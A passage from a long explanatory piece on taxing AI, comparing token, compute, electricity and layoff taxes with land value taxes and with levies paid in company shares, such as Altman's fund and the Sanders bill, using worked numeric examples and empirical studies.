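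Chen and colleagues also found that audits work better when they concentrate on fewer companies. Companies had to apply for the Chinese tax break and go through a special audit, which made relabeling harder than it would be under a credit open to everyone. A tax on a few large AI developers would have a similar advantage over a robot tax on every employer, which would spread auditors much more thinly.

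### Window taxes and three-wheeled motorcycles

Britain taxed houses by their number of windows from 1696 to 1851. The government used windows as a proxy for wealth, much as electricity or tokens would be a proxy for AI use. In *The Window Tax*, Schwab and Oates (2014) collected local tax records to see how people responded.

Between 1747 and 1757, a house with nine windows or fewer was exempt from the window tax. A house with 10 to 14 was taxed sixpence for every window, including the first nine, so the tenth window added five shillings. In a sample of 493 homes, mostly in the town of Ludlow, 18.9% had exactly nine windows and only 4.3% had ten. In 1761, the government began taxing houses with eight windows. In a sample of homes from the next few years, 28.2% had exactly seven, compared with 3.0% in the earlier sample. The two samples come from different parts of England, but that is unlikely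 to explain such a large jump.

Some of these people really did use fewer windows. They bricked them up or built darker houses, and the poor ventilation helped to spread diseases such as typhus. Others relabeled, by boarding up a window until the tax collector had gone or storing a few sacks of grain in a room to hide that they lived in it. Tax collectors stretched the definition of a window too, and a Cambridge professor paid tax on a hole in the wall of his coal cellar.

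Schwab and Oates estimate that the excess burden was 13.6% of the revenue, in a simulation that assumes the tax doubled the price of a window. Households that stopped at nine windows to avoid the tax paid nothing, so their whole loss was excess burden. Poor families in shared buildings had little chance to avoid the tax because assessors added up the windows of all the flats, so two families with six windows each owed tax on twelve.

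An exemption for small AI developers could have the same effect as the tenth window. Suppose a 3% revenue tax exempts developers with revenue below $100 million. A developer with $99 million in revenue owes nothing, while one with $101 million owes $3.03 million. If the tax covered only revenue above $100 million, the second developer would owe $30,000, and developers would have little reason to stop growing at the threshold. A larger developer could still split itself in two to get the exemption twice, unless the law treated related companies as one.

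Companies also invent products to fit tax rules. *Buenas notches* (Slemrod 2013) describes how Indonesia's low tax on motorcycles led to a three-wheeled model with benches for up to eight passengers. When Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, sellers soon offered a truck with glass windows and upholstered seats in the back.

Kleven and Slemrod (2009) developed a theory of such products in *A characteristics approach to optimal taxation and tax-driven product innovation*, and Gillitzer, Kleven and Slemrod (2017) extended it in *A characteristics approach to optimal taxation*. They describe each product by its characteristics, such as a vehicle's number of wheels and seats, and ask where a government should draw the line between tax rates. The more alike two products are, the closer their tax rates should be.

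By this reasoning, a government shouldn't tax chatbots heavily and exempt search engines with a built-in model. Suppose a chatbot is worth $20 a month to a customer, a search engine that answers most of the same questions is worth $19, and both cost the same before tax. A $2 tax on the chatbot leads her to choose the search engine, so she loses $1 of value and the government collects nothing.

### Counting tokens

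A token can be a whole word or part of one. Each developer decides how its models split text, so the same report might be 1.3 million tokens for one developer's model and 1 million for another's. At 50 cents per million tokens, the tax on that report would be 65 cents for the first and 50 cents for the second. A developer could also reduce its tax by switching to longer tokens and charging more for each one, so that customers pay the same for the same work.

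Irwin and colleagues aren't very worried about developers using longer tokens to reduce their tax, because they expect the tax to encourage developers to split text more efficiently and so use less energy. They are partly right, since a model that processes fewer tokens usually does less computing. But developers would also have reason to use longer tokens when doing so saves tax and little else. Irwin and colleagues are more concerned that the same sentence can take more tokens in one language than in another, so people could owe more tax because of the language they speak.

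Many models also generate reasoning text before they answer, and customers may not see it. An answer of 500 tokens might follow 10,000 hidden ones. If the tax leaves out hidden tokens, developers have a reason to move more work into them. If it includes them, the government depends on a count that only the developer can see. A dishonest developer would report a high number to its customers, who pay by the token, and a low number to the government. The government could catch this by comparing tax returns with customers' bills, but not if customers pay a flat fee.

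A percentage tax is also hard to apply when a flat fee covers both AI and other features. Suppose a $30 monthly subscription to office software includes an AI feature. A 10% tax on the AI part is 30 cents if the seller values the feature at $3, and $1 if it values the feature at $10. The seller will prefer the lower figure. A tax per token avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the feature's price.

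When a company runs AI for its own use, there is no price to tax. Faivre and Cen warn that a tax on access to other companies' models could encourage companies to develop AI in-house. They suggest a tax on all data centre computing, including the owner's own use, but it would have to be a fixed amount per unit. They think few ordinary companies would build their own AI from scratch to avoid a low tax. But the insurer doesn't need to build anything if it can download an open-weight model.

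### Fixed amounts and percentages

The price of tokens varies widely between models and can fall quickly, so the same fixed tax can be trivial or enormous.

| Price per million tokens before tax | Tax of 50 cents per million | Tax of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 5% of the price | 50 cents |
| $2 | 25% of the price | 10 cents |
| 50 cents | 100% of the price | 2.5 cents |

If a model's price started at $10 and halved every year, it would be about 63 cents after four years. A fixed 50-cent tax would have risen from 5% of the price to 80% without any vote to increase it.

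A fixed tax per token can also push customers towards more expensive models. Suppose an insurer can do a job with 1 million tokens from a model priced at $10 per million, or with 12 million tokens from one priced at 50 cents per million. The job costs $6 with the cheap model, so the insurer uses it. If sellers pass on a tax of 50 cents per million tokens in full, the job costs $12 with the cheap model and $10.50 with the expensive one. The insurer switches and pays $4.50 more than before, of which the government gets 50 cents. With a 5% tax on the price instead, the insurer would have kept the cheap model and paid 30 cents in tax.

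The unit taxed matters as much as the rate. Tom Steyer, who was running for governor of California, proposed a tax of "a fraction of a cent" per unit of data that large AI companies process, but he didn't say what fraction. For a model priced at $10 per million tokens, a tax of a tenth of a cent per token would add $1,000 per million tokens, or 100 times the price. The same tax charged per million tokens would raise almost nothing.

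A developer gains nothing under a percentage tax by making its tokens longer, because its customers' bills stay the same. The tax also remains the same share of the price as prices fall. But it needs a genuine price to apply to. The Casar bill would use the market value of the tokens a company processes, so somebody would have to estimate what free and internal tokens are worth.

### Three stages of audit

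Irwin and colleagues favour a percentage of the bill, but they still want to verify token counts, which could help to reveal unreported sales. They propose an audit with three stages, run by the cloud company whose computers the developer uses:

1. The cloud company compares the developer's token count with its own records, without seeing how the model works inside.
2. If that fails, the developer pays tax on the average number of tokens for that type of model. Norway has used a similar method to tax oil companies.
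3. If that fails too, the developer has to show outside auditors how its model produced the text.

Token counts aren't reliable yet. A developer can hide reasoning tokens, count the same text in several valid ways or secretly replace an expensive model with a cheaper one. Irwin and colleagues suggest research into watermarks, statistical patterns in a model's output that could identify the model and help verify the count. They also suggest secure hardware that could confirm the count as the model runs.

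The second stage requires someone to maintain current averages for every type of model and language. It also allows some underreporting. If the average is 2,000 tokens per answer, a developer that reports 800 still pays tax on 2,000, but one that uses 5,000 can report 2,000 and avoid tax on the other 3,000.

Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that only the third stage would work today. Developers would also resist this stage most, because it could expose trade secrets. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same rules to developers that own their data centres, such as Google, but these companies would then be checking their own tax returns.

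### Operations, chips, electricity and layoffs

A tax on computing operations avoids the problem of splitting text, but the law has to define an operation. Developers can run a model with 16-bit numbers or round them to four bits, which makes the calculations cheaper and slightly less accurate. If the law counts a four-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one, rounding cuts the tax by 75%. If it counts them equally, the tax is a much larger share of the cost of four-bit calculations.

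Irwin and colleagues object that the tax would also fall as models improve. If a developer finds a way to produce the same 1,000 tokens with half as many operations, it owes half as much tax, even though the text replaces just as much human work. The developer really does use less computing, so this isn't relabeling. It is a problem if the government wants to tax the replacement of workers, but not if it wants to save electricity.

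Chips are physical objects sold by a few large companies, so they are relatively easy to count. Deciding which ones to tax is harder. If the tax covers only chips above a certain speed, chip makers will design products just below it, as Nvidia did with the H20 under US export limits. A tax on all chips would also fall on phones and cars.

Utilities already measure electricity, and companies can't change a meter reading by renaming what they do. But a data centre's meter doesn't separate AI from email, banking or video. Faivre and Cen ask, for example, whether electricity counts as AI use when it powers a search engine whose results indirectly produce data for training AI. A tax limited to AI electricity would give companies a reason to attribute as little of their electricity use as possible to AI.

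*Should Robots Pay Taxes?* (Abbott and Bogenschneider, 2018) suggests a tax on layoffs that the US Treasury attributes to automation. States already track layoffs because employers with more of them pay more for unemployment insurance. Companies might rush to lay off workers before the tax begins, so the proposal would count employees from an earlier date.

That wouldn't stop companies from shrinking slowly. If 15% of an insurer's 1,000 claims handlers leave each year and AI takes over their work, the insurer has 522 handlers after four years and hasn't laid anyone off. It could also hire its handlers through a contractor and later cancel the contract. The tax would fall mainly on companies that have to cut jobs quickly, perhaps because they are already in trouble.

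A tax on layoffs also misses companies that never hired people. In *Does the Tax Code Favor Robots?*, Hemel imagines an old bar that replaces a bartender with a machine and a new bar that has used machines from the start. Only the old bar owes the tax. It can't raise its prices without losing customers to the new one, so its owners bear the tax.

Abbott and Bogenschneider also discuss an extra tax on companies whose profits are high compared with what they pay their employees. The new bar could owe this tax too, and so could a drug company with a valuable patent and few staff, even if it had never automated a job. Contractors would also distort this tax, but in the other direction, because a company that uses them has a smaller payroll and looks more automated than it is.

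### Limiting the gain from relabeling

Supporters of AI taxes can reply that every tax requires drawing lines between categories. Slemrod notes that many US states tax restaurant meals but not groceries, so they have to decide whether to tax a supermarket's salad bar. Income taxes treat a company's debt differently from its shares, although some investments have features of both. Governments raise a lot of money from these taxes despite the hard cases.

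How much companies relabel depends largely on how much they can save. The insurer that relabeled $3 million of its AI services did so because the tax rate was 10%. At 2%, each million would save it only $20,000, so it would break even on the first million and not relabel the rest. A broad tax also reduces the savings. If a value-added tax applies to consulting and tokens at the same rate, the insurer's supplier gains nothing by labeling its AI services as consulting.

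But a broad value-added tax doesn't make AI more expensive relative to other products, so it can't do what supporters of robot taxes want. Faivre and Cen also suggest taxing something easy to measure, such as a data centre's electricity. This raises the cost of AI, but also of everything else the data centre does. In Virginia, a company that streams films owes the same $11 per megawatt-hour as one that runs a chatbot, so people who watch films may bear part of the tax.

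## Land value taxes and why current landowners bear them

A land value tax is an annual tax on what a plot would be worth without its buildings. Economists from Adam Smith to Milton Friedman have favoured it over most other taxes, and some now suggest using it to tax the gains from AI. A company might avoid a tax on an AI service by renaming the service or running it in another country, but a landowner can't move a plot of land.

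### The argument from Ricardo and George

In 1817, the economist David Ricardo explained why some land earns rent and other land doesn't. Suppose the worst field in use barely covers a farmer's costs, so its owner can't charge anything for it. A better field grows $10,000 more worth of wheat a year for the same work, and farmers compete for it until its rent reaches $10,000. If the government then taxes the owner $2,000 a year, he can't raise the rent to $12,000, because the farmer would do better on the rent-free field.

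The American writer Henry George built a political movement on this idea with *Progress and Poverty* (1879), which called for a tax on land to replace other taxes. The argument has three premises:

1. The amount of land is fixed, so a tax doesn't lead anybody to produce less of it.
2. Land can't leave the place that taxes it.
3. Rent depends on what users will pay for a site, and a tax on the owner doesn't change that.

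A landowner who already charges as much as users will pay can't pass the tax on to them. Leaving the plot empty doesn't help, because the owner would lose the rent and still owe the tax.

Supporters also consider the tax fair, usually on the grounds that land gets most of its value from the society and economy around it and not from its owner's effort (Goodwin-Hawkins, 2026, *A Land Value Tax for Wales?*). A new railway station, for example, makes nearby plots more valuable even if their owners did nothing.

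### How the tax changes the price of land

Capitalization is the immediate change in an asset's price that reflects all the future taxes expected on it. If land yields $10,000 a year and investors want a 5% return, they will pay $200,000 for it, because 5% of $200,000 is $10,000. The table shows the effect of a new permanent tax of $2,000 a year.

| | Before the tax | After the tax |
|---|---|---|
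| Rent the user pays | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Tax | – | $2,000 |
| Income left for the owner | $10,000 | $8,000 |
| Price of the land | $200,000 | $160,000 |

Suppose a plot of land earns $10,000 a year in rent and sells for $200,000, a 5% return. A permanent tax of $2,000 a year leaves $8,000 of the rent, so the price falls to $160,000. The current owner loses $40,000, whether she sells the land or keeps it. A later buyer pays the tax every year but loses nothing, because the lower price means he still earns 5% on what he paid. The government's new income is also worth $40,000 at 5% interest, so there is no excess burden.

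If people expect the tax to be permanent, the owner's loss is the annual tax divided by the discount rate, which is the rate of return that investors want. A $2,000 annual tax costs her $40,000 at 5% but $80,000 at 2.5%. If everyone were sure that the tax would end after two years, like Virginia's electricity tax, the land's price would fall by only about $3,700 at 5%.

Landowners take the loss when people start to expect the tax, which may be years before anybody pays it. If buyers think there is an even chance of a $2,000 tax, they may offer only $180,000 for the land before the government has decided.

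### Two studies of the same Danish reform

Denmark has taxed land since 1926, and its municipalities set their own rates. A 2007 reform merged most municipalities into larger ones, each of which had to choose a single rate. Some landowners' taxes rose and others' fell for reasons that had little to do with their local housing market.

*Land Taxes and Housing Prices* (Høj, Rahbek Jørgensen and Schou, 2017) used the reform to test for capitalization. In 2003, houses cost almost the same on average in areas where the tax would later rise as in areas where it would fall. By 2007, prices had risen by 45% in the areas facing a tax increase and 52% in those facing a cut. The gap began to open after the government announced the reform in 2004, as expected if buyers anticipated the tax changes.

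Høj and colleagues used 211,209 house sales to estimate that an extra tax of 0.1% of a home's value lowered its price by about 4.3% in 2007. On a home worth 1 million kroner, an extra 1,000 kroner a year reduced the price by about 43,000 kroner. That is full capitalization at a discount rate of 2.3%, which is close to the rates at which Danish households could save or borrow. The effect was much smaller in 2008, but they set that year aside because of the financial crisis and a large revaluation of land. The published version, *Land Tax Changes and Full Capitalisation* (2018), reached the same conclusion.

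*The Incidence and Efficiency of Land Value Taxation* (Nielsson, Wroblewski and Yding, 2024) studied the same reform and found that it had no effect on house prices. Using data up to 2019, the researchers followed homes that sold more than once and compared neighbouring areas that had merged. They also reproduced the earlier result and traced it to holiday homes. Areas where the tax fell had more holiday homes, and prices there diverged from those in other areas at about the time of the reform. Once the researchers removed holiday homes from the data and controlled for their share of the local housing, the effect disappeared.

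They suggest that Danish rent control may explain why prices didn't fall. About half of Danish households rent, and the most common types of rent control let landlords add tax increases to the rent. Suppose a tenant would pay up to $13,000 to rent a plot, but the rules limit the rent to $10,000 plus tax. A $2,000 tax raises the rent to $12,000. The landlord still keeps $10,000, so the land is still worth $200,000 and the tenant bears the whole tax.

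This explanation is incomplete, because Nielsson and colleagues also found no effect on the prices of single-family homes, more than 80% of which are owner-occupied. It isn't clear why a buyer would pay the same price for a house with a higher tax.

Nielsson and colleagues have the better evidence on this reform, because they show what produced the earlier result. But the margin of error in their estimate allows for up to about two-fifths of full capitalization if buyers discount future taxes at 3.4%, the return on Danish housing that the study cites. If prices really didn't fall, owners who sold passed the future tax payments on to the buyers.

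The study supports the other half of the theory, that a land tax does little harm to the economy. Higher land taxes didn't reduce housing construction. They also didn't lead owners to develop empty plots, though George had hoped they would.

### Ordinary property taxes

Most countries tax land and buildings together. Suppose a landlord has a $200,000 flat on land worth $100,000, and the government introduces a 1% property tax. In theory, the landlord bears the $1,000 that falls on the land. But builders won't put up new flats until rents cover the $2,000 that falls on the building, so tenants eventually pay that part. In a city with no room for more flats, the landlord would bear the full $3,000.

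*Capitalization of Property Taxes in Norway* (Borge and Rattsø, 2014) found that property taxes were fully capitalized into home prices. An extra tax of 0.1% of a home's value lowered its price by nearly 3.5%.

Studies of rents reach very different results. In *Welfare Effects of Property Taxation*, Löffler and Siegloch (2024) used 5,500 local tax changes in Germany and found that landlords passed 83% of the tax on to tenants. In an earlier version, they found that landlords passed on less where housing supply was inelastic, as the theory predicts.

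Two American studies found that landlords passed on to tenants a tax that rose for their building but not for its neighbours, which competition should prevent. *A Test for Pricing Power in Urban Housing Markets* (Watson and Ziv, 2024) found this in New York, and *Property Tax Pass-Through to Renters* (Baker, 2025) found it in Berkeley, California. California limits increases in a property's taxable value to 2% a year until it is sold, then resets the value to the purchase price. When one Berkeley apartment building changed hands in 2017, its annual tax rose from $9,400 to $95,000.

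*Who Really Pays*, a 2025 conference paper, found no sign that rents rose across the market after a reassessment raised Philadelphia's property tax by more than 30%, but it covers only the short term. Baker also cites a 1994 study by Carroll and Yinger that found little effect on rents in the Boston area.

| Study | Place | Share of the tax that reached tenants |
|---|---|---|
| Löffler and Siegloch | Germany | 83% |
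| Watson and Ziv | New York City | 75–130% |
| Baker | Berkeley | 50–89% |
| *Who Really Pays* | Philadelphia | No sign of an increase |
| Carroll and Yinger | Boston area | 9–16% |

Baker suggests that long-standing landlords in Berkeley don't track market rents and charge too little. A new owner faces a much higher tax bill and raises the rent to the market level. The new tenants in the study had no rent control, so their landlords could have charged more before the sale. This is a problem for the third premise, because a landlord who has been undercharging can respond to a land tax by raising the rent.

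### Whether AI's gains reach landowners

If AI makes people richer, they will compete for homes in the same places. Suppose a town has no room to build, and each home rents for $20,000 a year, of which $12,000 pays for the building and $8,000 for the land. If incomes double and people spend the same share on housing, rents rise to $40,000. The building still costs $12,000, so the land now earns $28,000, three and a half times as much.

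Growiec and colleagues also point out that data centres and factories need land, and that the return to land has risen over recent decades as technology improved. A data centre can greatly raise the value of a particular site. If farmland is worth $50,000 an acre and an operator offers $2 million an acre, an owner who sells 20 acres gains $39 million.

But that gain is small compared with the rest of the project. A data centre on those 20 acres that uses 40 megawatts could run about 27,000 chips. At $40,000 each, the chips cost about $1.1 billion, compared with $40 million for the land. If the chips rent for $3 an hour around the clock, customers pay about $700 million a year. A 5% return on the land is $2 million a year, so even a tax that took all the land's income would collect only about 0.3% of what customers pay for computing.

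Growiec and colleagues cite Trammell and Patel's estimate that natural resources, including land, earn less than 5% of all income. That share has been fairly flat and may take a long time to rise much. In Growiec and colleagues' model, most income eventually goes to hardware owners, but the model doesn't include land, so it can't rule out that land becomes scarce too.

How much of the gain from AI ends up in land prices also depends on who receives it. A thousand families with higher wages push up land prices more than one shareholder with the same total gain, because they bid for more homes. Land prices could rise sharply around San Francisco and fall in a town where an insurer has replaced its claims handlers with AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has proposed taxing company shares as well as land.

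Some advocates of land taxes see AI as a new reason to adopt them. *Korinek & Lockwood — Public Finance in the Age of AI*, a 2026 page on a pro-land-tax wiki, argues that no proposed AI tax has as clean a target as a land tax does. This is a reasonable point about efficiency, since it is hard to tell how much of an AI company's profit is rent, but it doesn't show that AI's gains will end up with landowners.

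### Land and things that only look fixed

Korinek and Lockwood suggest that other fixed resources, such as radio spectrum, satellite orbits, rare earth deposits and unique datasets, may become more important in an economy built on AI. They warn that heavily taxing a resource that only looks fixed would slow growth. A resource is not really fixed if a high price brings more supply.

| Resource | Does a high price bring more supply? |
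|---|---|
| Land | Hardly, apart from land reclaimed from the sea |
| Radio spectrum | No, though better equipment can fit more data into it |
| Rare earths | Yes, because companies search for new deposits |
| AI chips | Yes, once companies have built more factories |
| Grid connections | Yes, but it can take years |
| Datasets | Not for old records, but yes for new data |

A grid connection can earn as much during a shortage as a prime piece of land. Suppose a connection adds $5 million a year to a site's earnings, and building another costs the equivalent of $2 million a year. Developers then have good reason to build more. If the government took $4 million a year from each connection, developers would keep only $1 million, which is less than the cost of building, so they wouldn't build any. Current owners would bear the tax at first, but the shortage would last longer and computing would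 stay expensive for customers.

A land value tax could accidentally tax improvements to the land. For example, if an assessor counts a grid connection as part of the land's value, the owner pays more tax for having built it.

Datasets are harder to classify. A tax on licensing a newspaper's archive from the 1990s can't reduce the number of articles in it. But if publishers expect the same tax on future archives, they may hire fewer journalists.

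### How much a land tax could raise

A land tax lowers the price of land, which shrinks the tax base. The table shows how much revenue different tax rates would raise from the plot that earns $10,000 a year, again assuming a 5% discount rate and full capitalization.

| Annual tax, as a share of the land's price | Price of the land | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | – |
| 1% | $166,667 | $1,667 |
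| 5% | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| 20% | $40,000 | $8,000 |

A government that estimated the revenue from a 5% tax using the land's original price would expect $10,000 but collect only $5,000. The revenue can't exceed the $10,000 that the land earns, however high the rate.

The same limit applies to a whole country. US taxes come to about 25% of GDP. If natural resources earn less than 5% of national income, taxing all of those earnings would raise less than about a fifth of current tax revenue, and property taxes already take some of them. Korinek and Lockwood say that taxes on fixed resources can raise only limited revenue. The wiki quotes their recommendation to tax land but leaves out this caveat, which directly follows it.

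### Valuation

Buyers usually pay one price for a house and its land, so an assessor has to estimate how much of it is for the land. Suppose a property is worth $500,000, with $300,000 for the building and $200,000 for the land. If the assessor values the building at $270,000, the land appears to be worth $230,000. A 10% underestimate of the building therefore makes the land tax 15% too high. An owner can also try to reduce the tax by arguing that the building accounts for more of the price.

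Valuing land has been difficult even in Denmark, which has long experience and detailed property records. Its 2008 revaluation raised the average assessed value of land under single-family homes by 50% in one year, with large differences between homes. *What Would a Land Value Tax Actually Do?* (Neidle, 2026) models a British land tax and finds sharp price falls concentrated at the top of the market, but this result depends on uncertain estimates of land value.

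### Owners with little cash and recent buyers

A retired couple may live on land worth $400,000 but have an income of only $30,000. A 2% land tax would take $8,000 of that income. Denmark offers retired people subsidised loans to pay the tax, so that they don't have to sell their homes. Nielsson and colleagues found that higher land taxes didn't lead existing owners to sell. But areas where the tax rose ended up with a smaller share of homeowners over 60, probably because fewer older people moved there.

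Land belongs mostly to people who are better off. In Denmark, the top 30% of earners own nearly half of it by value, while over 80% of people in the bottom tenth own no property. Schwerhoff, Edenhofer and Fleurbaey (2022), in *Equity and Efficiency Effects of Land Value Taxation*, find that a government concerned only with efficiency should tax away all of land's value. If it also considers fairness, the best rate may be lower, depending on which households own the land.

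Recent buyers have the strongest complaint. Suppose a family bought the $200,000 plot last year with a $180,000 mortgage. The $2,000 tax lowers the plot's price to $160,000, so the family owes $20,000 more than it is worth. The previous owner, who may have held the plot for 30 years while its price rose, sold before the price fell and loses nothing.

Høj and colleagues recommend introducing changes in land tax gradually for this reason. But a gradual introduction helps less if the government announces the whole plan at the start. With full capitalization, a tax that rises by $200 a year until it reaches $2,000 in the tenth year still lowers the land's price by about $32,400 on the day of the announcement, compared with $40,000 for an immediate $2,000 tax.

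## Taxes paid in company shares

A company can pay a tax by issuing new shares to a public fund instead of spending cash. Its existing shareholders keep their shares but own a smaller part of the company. Paying in shares avoids a problem with land taxes, which a retired couple, for example, may struggle to find the cash to pay.

Suppose a company is worth $10 billion and has 100 million shares, so each is worth $100. It issues 25 million new shares to the fund. The business hasn't changed, so the company is still worth $10 billion, but it now has 125 million shares, each worth $80. The fund owns 20% of the company, a stake worth $2 billion, and the other shareholders have lost $2 billion.

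Such a tax can reach developers that don't yet make a profit, and the fund shares in any profits that come later.

### Five proposals

In 2021, Sam Altman proposed an American Equity Fund. Large companies would give the fund 2.5% of their value in shares every year, and landowners would pay it 2.5% of the value of their land in cash. Every adult citizen would receive a yearly payment. He didn't say how valuable a company would have to be to owe the tax.

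OpenAI returned to the idea in April 2026 with *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which proposed a public wealth fund with stakes in AI companies and in "the broader set of firms adopting and deploying A.I.", as quoted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: How to Tax AI*. In July, OpenAI offered the government 5% of its own shares, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). Tom's Hardware put that stake at $42.6 billion, based on the $852 billion valuation from OpenAI's March funding round, which is about $125 per American. The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI would donate the shares and that the plan would include similar stakes from Anthropic, Google and Meta, none of which had agreed.

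The economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman proposed a much lower rate in 2022. Large companies based in G20 countries would pay 0.2% of the value of their stock each year, and could pay in new shares. Their levy isn't specific to AI.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *Sharing the Algorithm*, propose a one-time tax on companies that own generative AI. Harpaz (2025), in *SSRN Review & Roundup*, notes that they leave the rate to politicians and that companies that qualify in later years would also owe the tax. A company could pay by issuing shares in itself, or by moving its AI into a separate entity and handing over part of that entity. Bearer-Friend and Polcz cite Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, as a recent precedent for payment in shares. It settled a lawsuit by giving the people who sued it a 23% stake.

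Their article led to a bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026. The bill covers companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics or AI models trained with at least 10^25 operations. A company that also does other business would have 90 days to separate it from the AI business, and only the AI business would owe the tax.

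| Proposal | Rate | Who pays | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2021 | 2.5% of value | Large companies | Every year |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | 5% of shares | Leading US developers, by agreement | Once |
| Saez and Zucman | 0.2% of value | Large companies based in G20 countries | Every year |
| Bearer-Friend and Polcz | Not fixed | Owners of generative AI | Once per company |
| Sanders | 50% of shares | AI companies with receipts above $200 million | Once, and again on new shares |

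### What 50% means in the Sanders bill

Under the "50% tax on the stock", the bill requires the government to hold half of all the company's shares immediately after the payment. A company with 100 shares therefore has to issue 100 new ones, as American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* calculates, so the rate is 100% of the old shares. If the tax were 50% of the old shares, the company would issue only 50 new ones, and the fund would own 50 of 150 shares, or a third.

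A company that underpays would owe enough to bring the fund's holding to 60%. For every 100 old shares, that means 150 new ones.

### A levy that nobody expected

Suppose the $10 billion company has to issue 100 million shares to the fund without warning. The share price drops from $100 to $50, and someone who held $10,000 of shares now holds $5,000. As with a tax on pure rent, the company has no reason to charge its customers more.

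Current shareholders bear the whole levy. As with a land tax, later buyers lose nothing because they pay less for the shares, and the share price can start to fall before the law passes.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz write that the tax would fall mainly on shareholders in successful technology companies, the people most able to pay. This is right if the tax comes as a complete surprise. They admit that any conclusion about future investment is speculative, but they expect investors to remain enthusiastic about AI shares despite the tax.

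### A levy every year

An annual levy is different because investors can anticipate it. If companies each year issue the fund new shares equal to 2% of their existing shares, the original holders own 1/1.02^10 of the company, or 82%, after ten years.

An investor who needs 8% a year puts $100 into such a company. It grows to $108, but after the levy her stake is worth $108/1.02, or $105.88. The levy takes 2.1 of the 8 percentage points, about a quarter of her normal return. She won't invest until the company can turn $100 into $110.16. Until then, the company builds less, and customers pay more or suppliers receive less.

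The table applies the same calculation to the two annual proposals.

| Annual levy | Original holders' share after ten years | Return left out of 8% | Part of the return taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saez and Zucman, 0.2% of value | 98% | 7.8% | 3% |
| New shares equal to 2% of old ones | 82% | 5.9% | 26% |
| Altman, 2.5% of value | 78% | 5.3% | 34% |

Altman wrote that the tax should be much smaller than companies' average growth rate. But growth is a poor guide to how much tax investors can afford. If everyone expects a company to grow by 20% a year, its shares are already expensive, so someone who buys them today may expect to earn only 8% a year.

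Saez and Zucman's levy would be harder to shift, partly because it is low and covers large companies in every industry. To avoid it, investors would have to move their money into smaller companies, bonds, property or countries outside the G20. They could avoid a levy on AI companies alone by buying shares in other industries.

### Whether investors would expect a repeat

A government that takes half of every large AI company in a one-time levy could do it again. Suppose investors think there is a 5% chance each year of another levy of the same size. Their expected loss is then 2.5% of their holdings a year, the same as under Altman's annual tax. A promise never to repeat the levy would help only if investors believed it, and a later Congress could break it.

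The tax in Senator Bernie Sanders's bill can also recur. Whenever a company later issues a share to somebody else, it has to issue another to the fund, although his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* calls the tax "one-time".

This makes it very expensive to raise money by selling shares. Suppose a developer that has already paid the levy sells $1 billion of new shares to build a data centre worth $1 billion. The new investors need shares worth $1 billion, but half of the data centre's value goes to the fund, so the existing private shareholders lose $500 million. They break even only if the $1 billion of spending creates $2 billion of value.

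The developer doesn't have this problem if it borrows the $1 billion or uses its own profits, because the fund then bears half the cost as a part-owner. The bill therefore favours companies that are profitable or can borrow easily. A young developer that loses money usually can't do either. If it builds less as a result, customers have fewer models to choose from and may pay more for them, so they bear part of a tax aimed at shareholders.

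Start-ups would also face a much larger jump in tax at the threshold than the window tax imposed at the tenth window. A company worth $4 billion with AI receipts of $199 million would owe nothing, but if it took in another $2 million, its owners would lose shares worth $2 billion. Some owners would turn customers away to stay below the threshold, and investors would pay less for a start-up that might eventually cross it.

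### Staff paid in shares

Many AI companies pay engineers partly in shares, and the bill covers these too, including shares that staff receive under promises made before the levy.

An engineer due 4,000 shares at $100 each expected $400,000, but after the levy the shares are worth $200,000. She can ask her employer to make up the difference, and her chances depend on who else would hire her. Every large AI company owes the levy, so a rival's shares are no better. A bank or a small start-up that doesn't owe it could offer her more. If enough engineers have such offers, AI companies have to raise their pay, and the shareholders and the fund bear the cost; otherwise, the engineers bear it.

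The bill gives companies a reason to switch new pay from shares to cash. If a company pays an engineer $100,000 in cash, the private shareholders bear $50,000 of it and the fund bears the rest. If it pays her $100,000 in new shares, it has to issue another $100,000 in shares to the fund, and the private shareholders bear the whole $100,000. Companies that are short of cash would find it hard to switch.

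### Incorporating abroad or staying private

The Center Square reported that policy analysts expected the bill to drive AI companies offshore. An existing American company would find it difficult to leave. If a foreign company takes it over, the bill still treats the foreign company as American when the old shareholders own more than half of it. The same applies when the managers stay mostly in the US and at least a quarter of the group's staff, payroll, assets or income is there. The bill makes an exception for groups with substantial business in the new home country.

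These rules don't stop a founder from starting a new company in Canada. The bill's definition of an AI company includes foreign ones, but US authorities would struggle to make them issue the shares. Over a decade, founders and engineers moving abroad could matter more than existing companies being unable to leave. Harpaz asks whether the US would harm its competitiveness by adopting such a tax alone.

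The bill covers unlisted companies and partnerships, so a company couldn't avoid the tax by staying off the stock market. Altman's 2021 plan was less strict, allowing a private company with revenue above $1 billion to postpone the tax for some years until it went public, or eventually pay in cash.

A tax paid in shares is harder for companies to avoid by reporting their profits in low-tax countries. A fund that owns half of the parent company also owns half of its foreign subsidiaries, so it still has a claim on profits that the company has moved abroad through licence fees. Bearer-Friend and Polcz list this among the advantages of the tax.

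### Taking shares, buying them and taxing cash flow

A government can acquire half of a company's future profits in other ways. If a project costs $100 and is worth $150 as soon as investors have paid for it, they gain $50. The table compares three ways for the government to get half of the project's future profits.

| | Government pays | Its half is worth | Investors' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying half at the market price | $75 | $75 | $50 |
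| 50% cash-flow tax | $50 | $75 | $25 |
| 50% levy in shares | $0 | $75 | −$25 |

If the government buys shares at the market price, it pays for the rent, so investors lose nothing and taxpayers get an ordinary investment. Under a cash-flow tax, the government pays half of the original cost through the write-off and takes half of the rent. Under the levy, it takes half of what investors put in as well as half of the rent, because it contributes nothing to the original cost. Investors who knew about the levy in advance wouldn't start this project, even though it is very good.

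The three also have different results if the project's value later drops to $60, which makes the government's half worth $30. The government has then lost $45 if it bought its stake and $20 if it used a cash-flow tax, but it is still $30 ahead if it used the levy.

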